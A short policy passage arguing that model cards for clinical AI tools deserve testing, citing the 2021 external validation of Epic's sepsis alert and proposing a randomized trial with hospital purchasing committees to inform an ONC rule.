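In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a tool from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at their hospital in Michigan, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A card stating where and how Epic had tested the tool would have given a hospital reason to run its own test, though a card with only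 Epic's scores might have reassured it.

ONC could find out cheaply how hospitals use model cards before it finishes the rule. Developers could count how often anyone opens the cards, but a low count would not prove them useless, since one committee that reads a card before a purchase can affect thousands of patients. A better test would be to give hospital committees several real tools whose accuracy independent researchers have already measured, and to give a random half of the committees the model cards as well. If the committees with cards were no better than the others at rejecting the bad tools or asking for further tests, ONC would have evidence, which it now lacks, for removing the requirement.
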